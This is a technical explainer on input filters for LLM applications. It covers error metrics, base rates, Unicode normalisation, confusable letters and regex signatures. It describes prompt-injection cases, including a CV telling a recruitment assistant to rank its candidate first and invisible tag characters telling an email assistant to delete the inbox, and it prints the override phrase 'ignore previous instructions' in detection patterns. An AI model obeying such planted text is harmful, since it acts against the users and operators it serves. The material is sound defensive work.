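# Hybrid rule-based and learned filters for LLM inputs: signatures, Unicode normalisation and score calibration

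## What an input filter does and how its errors are counted

An input filter is software that inspects text before it reaches a large language model (LLM), then allows it, blocks it or refers it for review. Companies that build chatbots, document assistants and automated agents on LLMs use these filters largely against prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. Many filters are hybrids that combine fixed rules, such as patterns typical of known attacks, with a trained classifier. The classifier is a smaller model that scores how closely each text resembles an attack.

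### From characters to tokens

When a customer types a question into a bank's chatbot, the message arrives as a string of characters, each represented by a number in Unicode, a standard covering the world's writing systems. The application inserts the string into a template after the operator's instructions (the system prompt) and any earlier turns of the conversation. A tokenizer then splits the combined text into tokens, the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary, and replaces each with an integer. A few of these integers represent control tokens, which are reserved for marking structure, such as the start of a system message. The model receives only the sequence of integers.

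By then the bank's instructions and the customer's message are in one sequence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many of the security problems of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which a database executes commands that an attacker has typed into a form field.

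A filter can sit at several points along this path. One that runs on the raw characters can find invisible characters, look-alike letters and text that spells out a control token. One that runs after tokenisation works on the tokens the model will receive, but depends on that model's tokenizer. Most classifiers have their own tokenizer, so the filter and the model may split the same message differently. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that run later still and use the LLM's own hidden states and gradients, which requires access to the model's internals. These are not strictly input filters, but their errors are counted the same way.

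The most common arrangement is a gateway that receives a single string, keeps no record of earlier requests and has no access to the LLM's output. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses this arrangement as its model. If an attacker spreads an attack over several messages, the gateway receives only one piece at a time.

User messages are also only part of the input. In retrieval-augmented generation, the application fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. An agent, an LLM that calls tools such as a mail client or a browser, receives each tool's result as new input. A filter that checks only the user's message will miss an instruction planted in a web page, so designers also check documents and tool results as they enter. Each extra check can also raise a false alarm. If a task involves twenty tool results and the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 18% of harmless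 tasks will trigger at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors for agents, reports both the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged tool output and the rate per output.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and harmful requests

NIST defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user, while in indirect prompt injection a third party plants the text in a resource that the model will later process, and the user is often the victim. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user that aims to get round restrictions on the model's output, such as its refusals. A harmful request asks for something the model ought not to supply, and needs no trick.

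A plain question about building a weapon is a harmful request. The same question inside a role-play meant to suppress the refusal is a jailbreak. A hidden instruction in a CV for a recruitment assistant to rank the candidate first is an indirect prompt injection, and a filter that looks for dangerous subject matter will miss it because it contains none.

Sources differ on whether prompt injection includes jailbreaking. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of LLM security risks, covers any prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways. It counts jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, in a passage that Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection* (2025) quotes. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as distinct techniques that can assist each other.

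This disagreement over terms matters because it affects the training data. Shire and Kim tested two of Meta's safety classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, on a set of prompt injections, and they caught 37% and 42% respectively. Llama Guard's training taxonomy covers general safety, so its low figure mostly reflects a mismatch between its purpose and the test. A model's purpose is not always clear, however. Shire and Kim classify Prompt Guard 2 as a broad safety model, while Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, use it as a specialised injection classifier. A published detection rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack the test set contained.

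### What rules and classifiers return

A rule returns match or no match. It is usually a signature, a fixed pattern that matches text typical of known attacks, written as a regular expression (a compact notation for describing sets of strings). The rule-based detector in *PIDS-Bench*, a typical example, has patterns for phrases that tell a model to drop its instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt, role-play triggers and signs of encoded text. It marks an input as an injection if any pattern matches, without weighting the patterns or computing a score.

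A classifier returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, and the filter acts when that number reaches a threshold. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that nine in ten texts with that score are attacks; calibration adjusts the scores so that they can be read as probabilities. Shire and Kim trained one classifier architecture five times, changing only the random seed, and each time picked the threshold that gave the best F1 score (a single figure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) on validation data. The five thresholds ran from 0.01 to 0.904, although the models performed almost equally well on the standard test. An engineer therefore can't assume that a threshold chosen for one trained model will suit the next version.

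Designers pair rules with learned classifiers because their weaknesses differ. A rule runs quickly, and an engineer can see which pattern fired. If the pattern catches innocent text, or a new attack appears, somebody can amend one line. But a pattern covers only the wordings its author foresaw. Kongmanee and Thanapattheerakul, in *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, argue that rules are insufficient as a first line of defence because natural-language input varies without limit. Their point is sound, although they write for TrendAI, which sells a classifier-based product. Their own classifier's precision and recall of about 0.96 come from a single dataset whose attacks, they concede, may lack variety.

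A classifier can catch reworded attacks that no written pattern covers, but its mistakes are harder to explain than a rule's. Shire and Kim's classifiers scored harmless texts about security as near-certain attacks. The researchers hypothesise that the models had learned vocabulary and sentence structure associated with attacks, but say they did not test this. Correcting such an error requires new training data, and even that may not work.

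Speed also favours a mixture. Lan and colleagues measured about 44 milliseconds per input for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 3.9 seconds for an LLM judge (GPT-5.5, prompted to estimate the probability of an attack), network delay included. NIST adds that detection models may fail on the same inputs as the LLM they guard. A regular expression misses many attacks, but it does not inherit a neural network's blind spots. These are reasons to try a combination, but only testing can show whether a given one catches more attacks at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

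### The error measures

Every input is either an attack or harmless, and the filter either flags it or does not. Three ratios come out of the resulting counts:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the filter flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks.

*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the FPR as Pr(A | ¬I), the probability of an alarm given that there is no intrusion. An analyst looking at an alarm needs the probability that there is no intrusion given the alarm. The two probabilities have different denominators, so nearly all alarms can be false even when the FPR is 1%.

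Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and FPR, though one may stay the same. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold using only harmless prompts and accept whatever recall results. They choose a maximum FPR, α, score a set of harmless prompts, and place the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With 1,000 harmless prompts and an α of 1%, about ten score above the threshold. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, instead set the threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data and accept the FPR that follows. The chosen FPR or recall holds only as long as new inputs resemble those used to set the threshold.

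Researchers use the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, and it equals the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Its weakness is that it averages recall over every FPR, including those at which no operator would run a filter. For example, a detector that ranks 5% of harmless inputs above every attack and the rest below every attack has an AUROC of 0.95, but its recall at an FPR of 1% is zero.

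Real detectors show milder versions of this. In tests by Lan and colleagues, the LLM judge had an AUROC of 0.897, against 0.871 for Jev, a commercial model trained to return usable probabilities. With thresholds set for a 1% FPR, however, Jev did better, catching 12.5% of attacks to the judge's 8.4%. Someone choosing by AUROC alone would have picked the worse model for a strict filter, and could hardly have known that both miss about nine in ten attacks at that FPR.

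Deployed filters often allow inputs with low scores, block those with high scores, and send those in a review band between them to a further model or a person. A blocked input never reaches the LLM, so, as Shire and Kim point out, the model cannot recognise an innocent question and answer it. A missed attack does reach the LLM, which may or may not follow it. Biswas (2026) found in *Confidently Wrong* that the attacks two production detectors missed were about as likely to succeed as those they caught. Against the target models, 39% to 44% of the missed attacks succeeded, and 37% to 46% of the caught ones would have succeeded.

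### When attacks are rare

Take 1,000,000 prompts, of which 0.1% are attacks, and a filter with 95% recall and a 1% FPR.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All prompts | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,940 alarms, 950 are real. That is a precision of 8.7%, or between ten and eleven false alarms for every true one, from a filter whose two headline figures look very good. The 0.1% here is the base rate, the share of attacks in the traffic. If π stands for the base rate, R for recall and F for the FPR, then

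precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The formula also shows that lowering the FPR would improve precision far more than raising recall would. Perfect recall would lift precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% would lift it to 49%. For nine alarms in ten to be real, the filter could flag only about one harmless prompt in 9,500.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that the field still had no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be.

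Evaluations of LLM detectors also show precision falling when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim's best classifier has an F1 above 0.98, but they calculated that its precision would be 0.893 with nine harmless inputs per attack and 0.070 with 999. Abbasi and colleagues studied a related kind of detector, which looks for hijacked agents in the record of their tool calls. In the eleven evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of only 0.076 at a 2% attack rate. AUROC does not depend on how common attacks are, because it compares attacks with harmless inputs one pair at a time.

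A filter with low precision can still be worth using, depending on what its errors cost. Lan and colleagues use illustrative costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a missed attack and 0.5 for a review. At those rates, the million prompts would cost 100,000 with no filter and 14,990 with every flagged prompt blocked. Sending the flagged prompts to a reviewer who never errs would reduce the cost to 10,470. Blocking breaks even with using no filter when a missed attack costs about 10.5 times as much as a false alarm. The ratio is surely higher than that for a bank's payment agent, but it may well not be for a chatbot that recommends recipes.

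The weak point in any such calculation is the base rate, which operators seldom know. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) does the same calculation for defences against fraud and impersonation, and recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate among the cases checked, which raises precision.

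### Kinds of evidence about filters

The most certain knowledge about filters comes from standards and proofs. The precision formula holds for every detector, and the Unicode standard specifies exactly which character sequences become identical after normalisation. However, operators cannot use a theorem to predict what attackers will send.

Benchmark experiments run several detectors on the same labelled inputs, so researchers can compare them fairly and change one thing at a time. The error rates depend on which inputs are in the test set. Attacks made up 88.2% of the test inputs in Lan and colleagues' study, and they warn against using its pooled results to predict performance in deployment. Shire and Kim give the same warning about their false-positive rates, which come from harmless texts chosen to be difficult. Their simulated attacker also never adapts to the filter, although a real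 one might.

An audit checks a complete filter for faults, using its actual rules, order of stages and thresholds. An ablation removes one part and measures what changes. Both methods can expose faults in how components interact, even when each component passed its own tests, but a fault found in one product may not exist in another.

Measuring how often a filter wrongly flags ordinary users' prompts requires real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore compared curated instructions with ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts from real chatbot users. Real traffic is much less useful for measuring recall, because attacks are rare. If 0.1% of prompts are attacks, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten, and each miss lowers the recall estimate by about ten percentage points.

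## What Unicode normalisation guarantees and what it leaves unchanged

A signature matches exact characters, but Unicode often allows the same text to be written in more than one way. The last letter of "café" can be the single character "é" or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, a mark that attaches to the letter before it. The two versions look the same on a screen, but a pattern written with one won't match the other. Unicode normalisation solves this by converting equivalent sequences to the same sequence. It doesn't solve the problems of invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets, so a filter needs separate steps for them.

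### Two kinds of equivalence and four forms

A character's number in Unicode is its code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. For example, "é" is U+00E9, "e" is U+0065 and the combining acute accent is U+0301. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), a standard annex usually called UAX #15, describes two ways sequences of code points can be equivalent.

Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look and behave the same. The two versions of "é" are one example. Another is the ohm sign (U+2126) and the Greek capital omega (U+03A9), which have separate code points for historical reasons.

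Compatibility equivalence is weaker than canonical equivalence. It links characters that have the same underlying identity but may differ in appearance or behaviour, such as the ligature "ﬁ" (U+FB01) and the letters "fi", or the superscript "²" (U+00B2) and the digit "2". It also links the fullwidth Latin letters used in East Asian typography to ordinary Latin letters, and the non-breaking space to the ordinary space.

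The names of the four forms follow from this. D stands for decomposition, C for composition and K for compatibility.

| Input | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "e" + accent (U+0065 U+0301) | U+00E9 | unchanged | U+00E9 | unchanged |
| Ohm sign (U+2126) | U+03A9 | U+03A9 | U+03A9 | U+03A9 |
| Ligature "ﬁ" (U+FB01) | unchanged | unchanged | "fi" | "fi" |
| Superscript "²" (U+00B2) | unchanged | unchanged | "2" | "2" |
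| Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Zero-width space (U+200B) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

Normalisation first breaks every character into its parts until none can be broken down further. It then sorts each run of combining marks by a class number that the standard assigns to every mark. NFD and NFKD stop there, while NFC and NFKC then recombine letters and marks wherever the standard has a suitable single character. For example, a capital D followed by a dot above (U+0307) and a dot below (U+0323) is already fully decomposed. The dot below has the lower class number, so sorting moves it in front of the dot above. NFC and NFKC then combine "D" and the dot below into "Ḍ" (U+1E0C) and leave the dot above as a separate mark. Typing the two dots in the opposite order gives the same result.

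NFC and NFKC differ only in the decomposition step, where NFKC also applies the compatibility mappings. It never puts a ligature back together.

All four normalisation forms leave ASCII text unchanged, so normalisation has no effect on an attack written in ordinary English letters, even if words are misspelled.

### The guarantees and the gap

Canonically equivalent strings always have the same NFC and the same NFD, and compatibility-equivalent strings always have the same NFKC and the same NFKD. A program can test for equivalence by normalising both strings and comparing the results.

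Each form is also idempotent, meaning that applying it again changes nothing. A gateway can safely normalise text that an earlier component may have already normalised, but it can't recover what that component removed, such as the superscript in "²" once it has become "2". If any step in a chain of normalisations is NFKC or NFKD, the whole chain amounts to a compatibility normalisation.

From Unicode 4.1 onwards, a string also normalises to the same result under every version that includes all of its characters. This condition may not hold when a filter and a tokenizer use libraries of different ages. The older library lacks decomposition data for newer characters, so its output may not count as normalised under the newer one. The Unicode Consortium also defines a stricter process that stops with an error at any unassigned code point. A chatbot filter that uses this process will reject each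 year's new emoji until someone updates its library.

These guarantees apply to the algorithm, but a program can still implement it incorrectly. Unicode 16.0 added characters in three scripts that break a shortcut in some optimised implementations. The Consortium publishes a test file that catches such errors.

Joining two normalised strings can produce a string that is not normalised. For example, the letter "a" and a combining circumflex (U+0302) are each in NFC, but the two in sequence are not, because NFC requires the single character "â" (U+00E2). Splitting does not cause this problem. Any part of a normalised string is itself normalised, so a filter can cut a long document into pieces without normalising them again.

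An LLM application joins strings every time it fills in its template. If a message begins with a combining mark and the software normalises the finished prompt, the mark can merge with the template character before it. A line break before the message prevents this, since combining marks don't merge with line breaks. Without one, the software has to renormalise only a few characters around the join.

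Normalisation can also lengthen text. NFC never makes a string more than three times as long, but NFKC can turn one Arabic ligature (U+FDFA) into 18 characters. A gateway that limits input length should check the length both before and after normalising.

Long runs of combining marks can also delay the output of normalisation software. The Consortium gives the extreme example of a digit followed by 10,000 umlauts, one dot below and a second digit. Because the dot must move to the front of the run, the software has to examine 10,003 characters before it can output any of them. The Consortium's format for streamed text avoids this by breaking up runs of more than 30 marks. No ordinary text comes near that limit, so a filter can treat a longer run as suspicious.

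### Characters that nobody sees

None of the four normalisation forms removes normally invisible characters such as zero-width spaces, joiners (which control whether neighbouring letters connect) and the controls for mixing left-to-right with right-to-left text. The Unicode standard classes these characters as default-ignorable, because a program that does not support them should display nothing in their place. If one appears in the middle of a word, it remains after NFKC, and the word fails to match its signature.

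A separate operation in the Unicode Standard, NFKC_Casefold, removes default-ignorable characters. It also applies the compatibility mappings and folds case, a more thorough kind of lowercasing that turns both "Straße" and "STRASSE" into "strasse". The result is in NFC. This suits a filter that compares texts, but is far too destructive for text that people will read.

Tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) are also default-ignorable, and filters should have a separate rule for them. Unicode's designers intended them as invisible labels for the language of a text. Most correspond to an ASCII character; the tag letter "g", for example, is U+E0067, while the ordinary "g" is U+0067. A message can therefore contain a whole English sentence in invisible characters.

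AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes an assistant that summarises emails. A message looks innocent to its recipient but contains an instruction in tag characters to delete the inbox, and the assistant may carry it out. AWS reports that many models can read tag characters, but gives no figures for how often they obey hidden text. An operator hardly needs such figures to justify removing the characters, because doing so loses little legitimate text. Their main remaining use is in the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, each of which consists of a black flag, a region code in tag letters and a closing tag. Without the tags, the model receives a plain black flag. AWS accepts that loss, but a filter can avoid it by permitting only those three exact sequences.

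If the filter strips the tag characters only for its own checks and then forwards the original text, the rules and the classifier will examine a harmless email while the model receives the hidden instruction. To prevent this, the filter must either remove the tag characters from the model's copy too, or convert them to the ASCII characters they mirror and check the result.

One pass may not remove every tag character. Java stores each one as a pair of 16-bit units, and AWS shows that deleting a tag character can bring two unpaired units together and form another. Its Java code therefore also deletes unpaired units and repeats the removal until the text stops changing. The loop always ends because each pass that changes the text shortens it.

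Bidirectional controls pose a different risk. They change the order in which a screen displays text, but the LLM receives the characters in the order in which they are stored, so the controls are more likely to mislead a human reviewer than the model. The same problem affects source code. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, the developer paultendo recounts that researchers disclosed a vulnerability based on these controls in 2021, and that compilers, editors and code review tools added checks for them.

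Deleting every bidirectional control character would disrupt legitimate Arabic and Hebrew text that contains Latin names or numbers. A review screen can instead show the text in stored order and mark each control.

### Letters that look alike

Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) and Latin "a" (U+0061) look identical in most fonts, but they are different letters, and no normalisation form turns one into the other. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), known as UTS #39, covers these confusable characters, mainly to protect identifiers such as domain names and usernames, where "paypal" with two Cyrillic letters could deceive a customer.

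The method reduces each string to a skeleton:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove all default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, a representative of all the characters that look like it, using a published data file.
4. Apply NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are the same. The full definition first puts right-to-left text into display order, which makes sense for comparing what a person sees. A filter can omit that step because the LLM receives the text in stored order.

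The mapping that produces the skeleton changes ordinary characters as well as odd ones, so the skeleton is not simply cleaned-up text with every odd letter replaced by an ordinary Latin one. In a worked example from the Unicode Consortium, the digit "1" becomes a lower-case "l". A capital "I" also becomes "l". A bug report by michaelbutler shows a software library's table of confusables pairing "m" with "rn". The Consortium's data files map only single characters, either to another character or to a sequence, so "m" must become "rn" rather than the reverse.

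The skeleton of "prompt" is then "prornpt", so a signature that looks for "prompt" will never match the skeleton of any text, even if an attacker typed the word normally. The words in the signature have to go through the same mapping, but mapping a whole regular expression as plain text can change what its operators apply to. For example, m+ (one or more "m"s) becomes rn+ (an "r" followed by one or more "n"s). The notation for "any digit" also fails, because it doesn't match a "1" that has become an "l". The safe method is to convert the literal words first and then build the expression around them.

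Unrelated words can also share a skeleton. "Modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern", and the Russian word "сор" (litter) has the same skeleton as "cop". A signature several words long will rarely match by accident, but a signature of one short word could do so often.

The order of lowercasing and computing the skeleton also affects the result. If the filter lowercases "INBOX" first, it gets "inbox", whose skeleton begins with "i". If it computes the skeleton first, the capital "I" becomes "l", and lowercasing then produces "lnbox".

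In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo reports a similar conflict. The confusables file and NFKC map 31 characters to Latin letters or digits that still differ after lowercasing. One is the long s of old printed books, "ſ", which the confusables file maps to "f" because it looks like one and NFKC maps to "s" because it is a form of that letter. The others are 16 styled versions of capital "I" and 14 styled zeros and ones. If NFKC runs first, "Congreſs" becomes "Congress" and matches a signature for that word. If the skeleton is computed first, the word becomes "Congrefs", which NFKC cannot correct.

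The skeleton is also less stable than the normalisation forms. The Consortium may change a character's prototype between versions, so an engineer who updates the data must also recompute every converted signature.

Libraries need checking as well. *Class Confusables*, from the documentation of the Java text-processing library Apache OpenNLP, describes the skeleton as NFD, mapping, then NFD again, and doesn't mention removing default-ignorable characters. If the code follows that formula, invisible characters will remain in the skeleton. A test with one zero-width space would show whether they do.

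A filter can also detect mixed scripts without rewriting the text. The Consortium's test lists the scripts each character belongs to and takes the intersection of those lists over the whole string. If the intersection is empty, the string mixes scripts. Digits and punctuation belong to every script, so they don't affect the result.

A mixed-script test catches "paypal" when some of its letters are Cyrillic, but misses "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. It also flags harmless text, such as a Russian message that names an English product, so a filter should test single words rather than whole messages. Even then, it will flag harmless names that mix scripts within a word, such as "Toys-Я-Us".

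All these tools are based on which characters look alike to a person. An LLM receives tokens rather than letter shapes, so a word with one letter from another script may or may not affect it as the attacker intends. Only experiments can show how often it does, and how much folding confusables improves detection.

### Damage to legitimate text

NFKC can change what a text means. If someone asks a maths tutor "What is 10²?", the normalised question is "What is 102?". NFKC also turns "2¼" into "21⁄4", with a fraction slash, which reads as twenty-one quarters. It converts script letters to plain ones, although the two often stand for different quantities in physics and mathematics. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares them to converting text to upper or lower case, which is useful for finding the core meaning but not always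 an acceptable change to the text.

Removing invisible characters can also change what a sentence means. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a Persian word means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C), which keeps two neighbouring letters from connecting, and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without the same character. In Sinhala, the first part of "Sri Lanka" loses its proper shape without a zero-width joiner (U+200D). A filter that strips these characters from everything it forwards will corrupt correct text in such languages, and a team that tests only in English will not notice.

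Many emoji depend on the joiner too. The emoji of a woman at a computer is encoded as a woman, a joiner and a laptop. Without the joiner, the model receives a woman followed by a laptop, which is seldom a serious loss.

The Unicode Consortium recommends allowing joiners and non-joiners in identifiers only where they normally make a visible difference, such as a non-joiner between two Arabic letters that would otherwise connect. A filter that uses these rules, plus one for emoji, can leave ordinary Persian alone and still flag a joiner between two English letters, where it does nothing useful. However, the Consortium admits that most of the sequences the rules allow in Tamil look the same with or without the joiner.

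### Rewriting, flagging or rejecting

Once a filter has found an unusual character, it can rewrite the text, pass it on with a warning or refuse it.

Rewriting the input lets the conversation continue without any action from the user. It is the natural choice for canonical differences, because NFC changes nothing that a reader should notice. With NFKC or the removal of joiners, the user may get an answer to a question they didn't ask, with no indication of why. Rewriting also destroys evidence unless the gateway keeps the original input.

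Flagging leaves the text unchanged. For example, the compiler for the programming language Rust computes a skeleton for every name in a program and warns the programmer if two different names have the same one, according to Rust's *CONFUSABLE_IDENTS*. The compiler can compare a suspicious name with the other names in the program, while an input filter has only its own list of signatures. The filter can still count mixed-script words or misplaced joiners and add the count to its other evidence about the message.

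Rejecting a character is simplest when it has no legitimate use in the application. For usernames, paultendo recommends converting to NFKC and then refusing any name that still contains a look-alike. After NFKC, only 605 of the roughly 6,565 mappings in the confusables file are still worth checking for this purpose, and he added by hand eight that the file lacked. His advice is sound for usernames, since a person whose first choice is refused can pick another, but it would be a poor rule for a chatbot, where a customer may want to quote a Russian sentence.

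Refusing all text that is not in NFKC would be worse still, because it would block anything containing a trademark sign, the single-character ellipsis that word processors insert, or a ligature copied from a PDF file.

AWS offers operators two ways to handle tag characters. Its sample code deletes them and forwards the rest of the message. Alternatively, operators can set up a "denied topic" in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the company's filtering product, with a written description of the forbidden characters and five sample phrases. A denied topic can block messages but not clean them, and AWS advises customers to test it for false alarms. A written description seems an odd tool for this job, because one numerical comparison can determine exactly whether a code point is in the forbidden range.

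Processing time is rarely the deciding factor in normalisation. The Unicode Consortium notes that checking whether text is in NFC is much faster than converting it, and that the first pass gives a definite yes or no for most strings. A gateway can therefore check every input and convert only those that fail.

### Which copy goes to which component

Much of the damage described above disappears if the gateway applies the destructive steps only to copies used for matching. A signature has no use for the difference between "10²" and "102", while the LLM may well need it. A workable arrangement has four copies of each message:

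| Copy | How the gateway makes it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No changes | The log and the human reviewer, with invisible characters marked |
| Clean copy | Remove tag characters (except in the three flags), then apply NFC | The LLM and the classifier |
| Match copy | Apply NFKC_Casefold to the clean copy | Signatures with case-folded wording |
| Skeleton | Apply the UTS #39 mapping to the match copy | Signatures with wording converted in the same way |

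A match in either of the last two copies counts. Checks for misplaced joiners must run on the clean copy because the match copy no longer contains any joiners. Checks for reserved delimiters must also run on the clean copy because the delimiters' exact spelling matters.

Removal of invisible characters comes before normalisation because deleting one can bring a letter and an accent together, and NFC must then combine them. If normalisation came first, the two would stay separate and the output would not be in NFC. Joining two normalised strings can cause the same problem.

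The match copy and the skeleton usually differ in length from the original, so character positions may not line up. This doesn't affect a filter that only blocks or allows input, but to highlight a suspicious passage for a reviewer or remove it, the gateway needs a record of which original characters produced which new ones. According to Apache OpenNLP, its skeleton does not preserve the original positions.

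The classifier should normally receive the same text as the LLM, because its score is meant to describe what the LLM reads. The skeleton would be a bad choice because normal training text probably doesn't contain strings like "prornpt", and nobody knows what the classifier's score for them would mean.

The classifier and the LLM may process different text even when given the same input, because the classifier's tokenizer may normalise it further. SentencePiece, a widely used tokenisation library, applies a form of NFKC by default. The tokenizer for uncased BERT, an older language model on which many classifiers are built, lowercases text and strips accents. A classifier whose tokenizer applies NFKC cannot distinguish "10²" from "102", whatever the gateway does. The tokenizer may also remove invisible characters before the classifier scores the text, in which case only a rule can report them.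 An engineer can check for such changes by tokenising a few test strings, decoding the tokens and comparing the result with the original.

Some designers may want the classifier to score both the clean copy and the match copy and use the higher score. This guards against disguised spelling when the tokenizer doesn't normalise. But it runs the classifier twice per message and gives each harmless message two chances to cross the threshold, so the threshold has to be set using the higher of the two scores on harmless text. Case folding may also shift scores if the classifier was trained on text with ordinary capitals.

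A check applies only to the exact string it ran on. If a gateway runs its signatures on the incoming message and a later component applies NFKC before calling the LLM, fullwidth letters become ordinary ones, and the prompt may contain a phrase or reserved delimiter that was not there during the check. Deleting characters after the check can have the same effect by joining separated fragments.

The remedy is to finish all rewriting first and check the result. The gateway can then compare the message text in the finished prompt with the clean copy that passed, and repeat the checks if they differ by even one code point.

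## How regex signatures and control-token checks work

After normalising a message, a gateway can run two kinds of fixed rule on it: regex signatures and control-token checks. Signatures can only provide evidence of an attack. Control-token checks look for text that spells out one of the model's reserved markers, and they can support a narrow guarantee.

### Building a signature

The best-known phrase in prompt injection is "ignore previous instructions". Used as a regular expression, the phrase matches exactly those characters, so it misses "Ignore all previous instructions". An engineer can widen it in small steps:

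1. Turn on case-insensitive matching, or run the pattern on the case-folded match copy, so that capitals make no difference.
2. Replace each space with `\s+`, which stands for one or more whitespace characters, so that a double space or a line break still counts.
3. Insert `(all\s+)?` before "previous". The question mark makes the group optional.
4. Replace "previous" with `(previous|prior)`, which accepts either word.
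5. Put `\b` at both ends. It matches a word boundary, the position where a run of letters, digits or underscores starts or stops.

The result is `\bignore\s+(all\s+)?(previous|prior)\s+instructions\b`.

| Text | Match? |
|---|---|
| "Ignore all previous instructions." | Yes |
| "She ignored previous instructions." | No, because of the extra "d" |
| "Today's security lesson is about the phrase 'ignore previous instructions'." | Yes, though harmless |
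| "Ignore previous instructions, I'd rather have the recipe with oat milk." | Yes, though harmless |

The word boundaries change little here, since hardly any English word ends in "ignore". They matter more for short words. *Input Detection Strategies for Prompt Injection*, an undated guide with sample code, gives a role-play pattern that starts with "you are", "act as" or "pretend to be" and has no boundaries. It therefore flags "Please send the contract as soon as possible", because "contract as" ends in "act as". It also flags "you are right", because the part meant to match a name in capitals accepts any letters when matching ignores case. Another of the guide's patterns allows "all" or "previous" before "instructions" but not both, so it misses the first sentence in the table. The code is only illustrative, but running the patterns on a few sentences would easily reveal these mistakes,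 which are easy to miss when reading them.

Word boundaries also depend on the engine and the language. Some engines count only ASCII letters as parts of words. Chinese and Japanese don't normally put spaces between words, so `\b` can't find where one ends. An English signature also won't match the same request in Spanish.

### What a pattern can't decide

A regular expression returns the same result for the same string, regardless of who wrote the string. A security lesson, a change to a recipe and an attack planted in a web page can all contain the same three words, and no pattern for those words can distinguish between them.

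The gateway often has information that isn't in the string, such as where the text came from. It could log a match in a typed message but block the same match in a web page that an agent fetched, where there is less reason for anyone to address the model.

A pattern can find quotation marks but can't determine whether the text inside is really a quotation, so if a signature exempts quoted phrases, an attacker can evade it by adding the marks. Regular expressions in the strict sense also can't match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so they are a poor way to work out which part of a structured file a phrase belongs to. A parser can split the file first and pass each part to the signatures separately.

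### Patterns that take too long

To allow any number of words between "ignore" and "instructions", an engineer might write `ignore\s+(\w+\s*)+instructions`, where `\w+` means one or more letters, digits or underscores. This pattern finds the right texts, but it can be slow to run because `\s*` also accepts no whitespace, which lets the group match a word whole or in several pieces.

Many engines, including the standard ones in Python and Java, search by backtracking. When one way of matching fails, they go back to the last choice and try another. "Please ignore the typos in my earlier message" doesn't match because the word "instructions" never comes, but a simple backtracking engine will try every way of dividing the text after "ignore" into groups before reporting failure. A word of k letters can be split in 2^(k−1) ways, so the six words, with 26 letters between them, can be divided in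 2^20 ways, or about a million. One more seven-letter word multiplies that by 64. This is called catastrophic backtracking, and an ordinary paragraph is enough to cause it. An attacker who discovers such a pattern can also stall the filter on purpose.

One remedy is to change the pattern to `(\w+\s+){0,5}`. Each word must then be followed by whitespace, so the engine can divide the text in only one way, and it stops after five words.

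The other remedy is an engine that can't backtrack, such as RE2, an open-source library from Google. RE2 reads the text once and keeps a list of all the places in the pattern that it could have reached. If a thousand ways of dividing the text lead to the same place, the list holds that place once, because the route to a place doesn't affect what can match next. For a pattern with m places and a text of n characters, the work is at most roughly proportional to m × n.

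To guarantee linear-time matching, RE2 omits a few features, such as backreferences, which require a later part of the text to repeat an earlier match. Signatures seldom need these features, but a rule written for another engine may not compile in RE2. Matching time still grows with input length, so a length limit remains useful.

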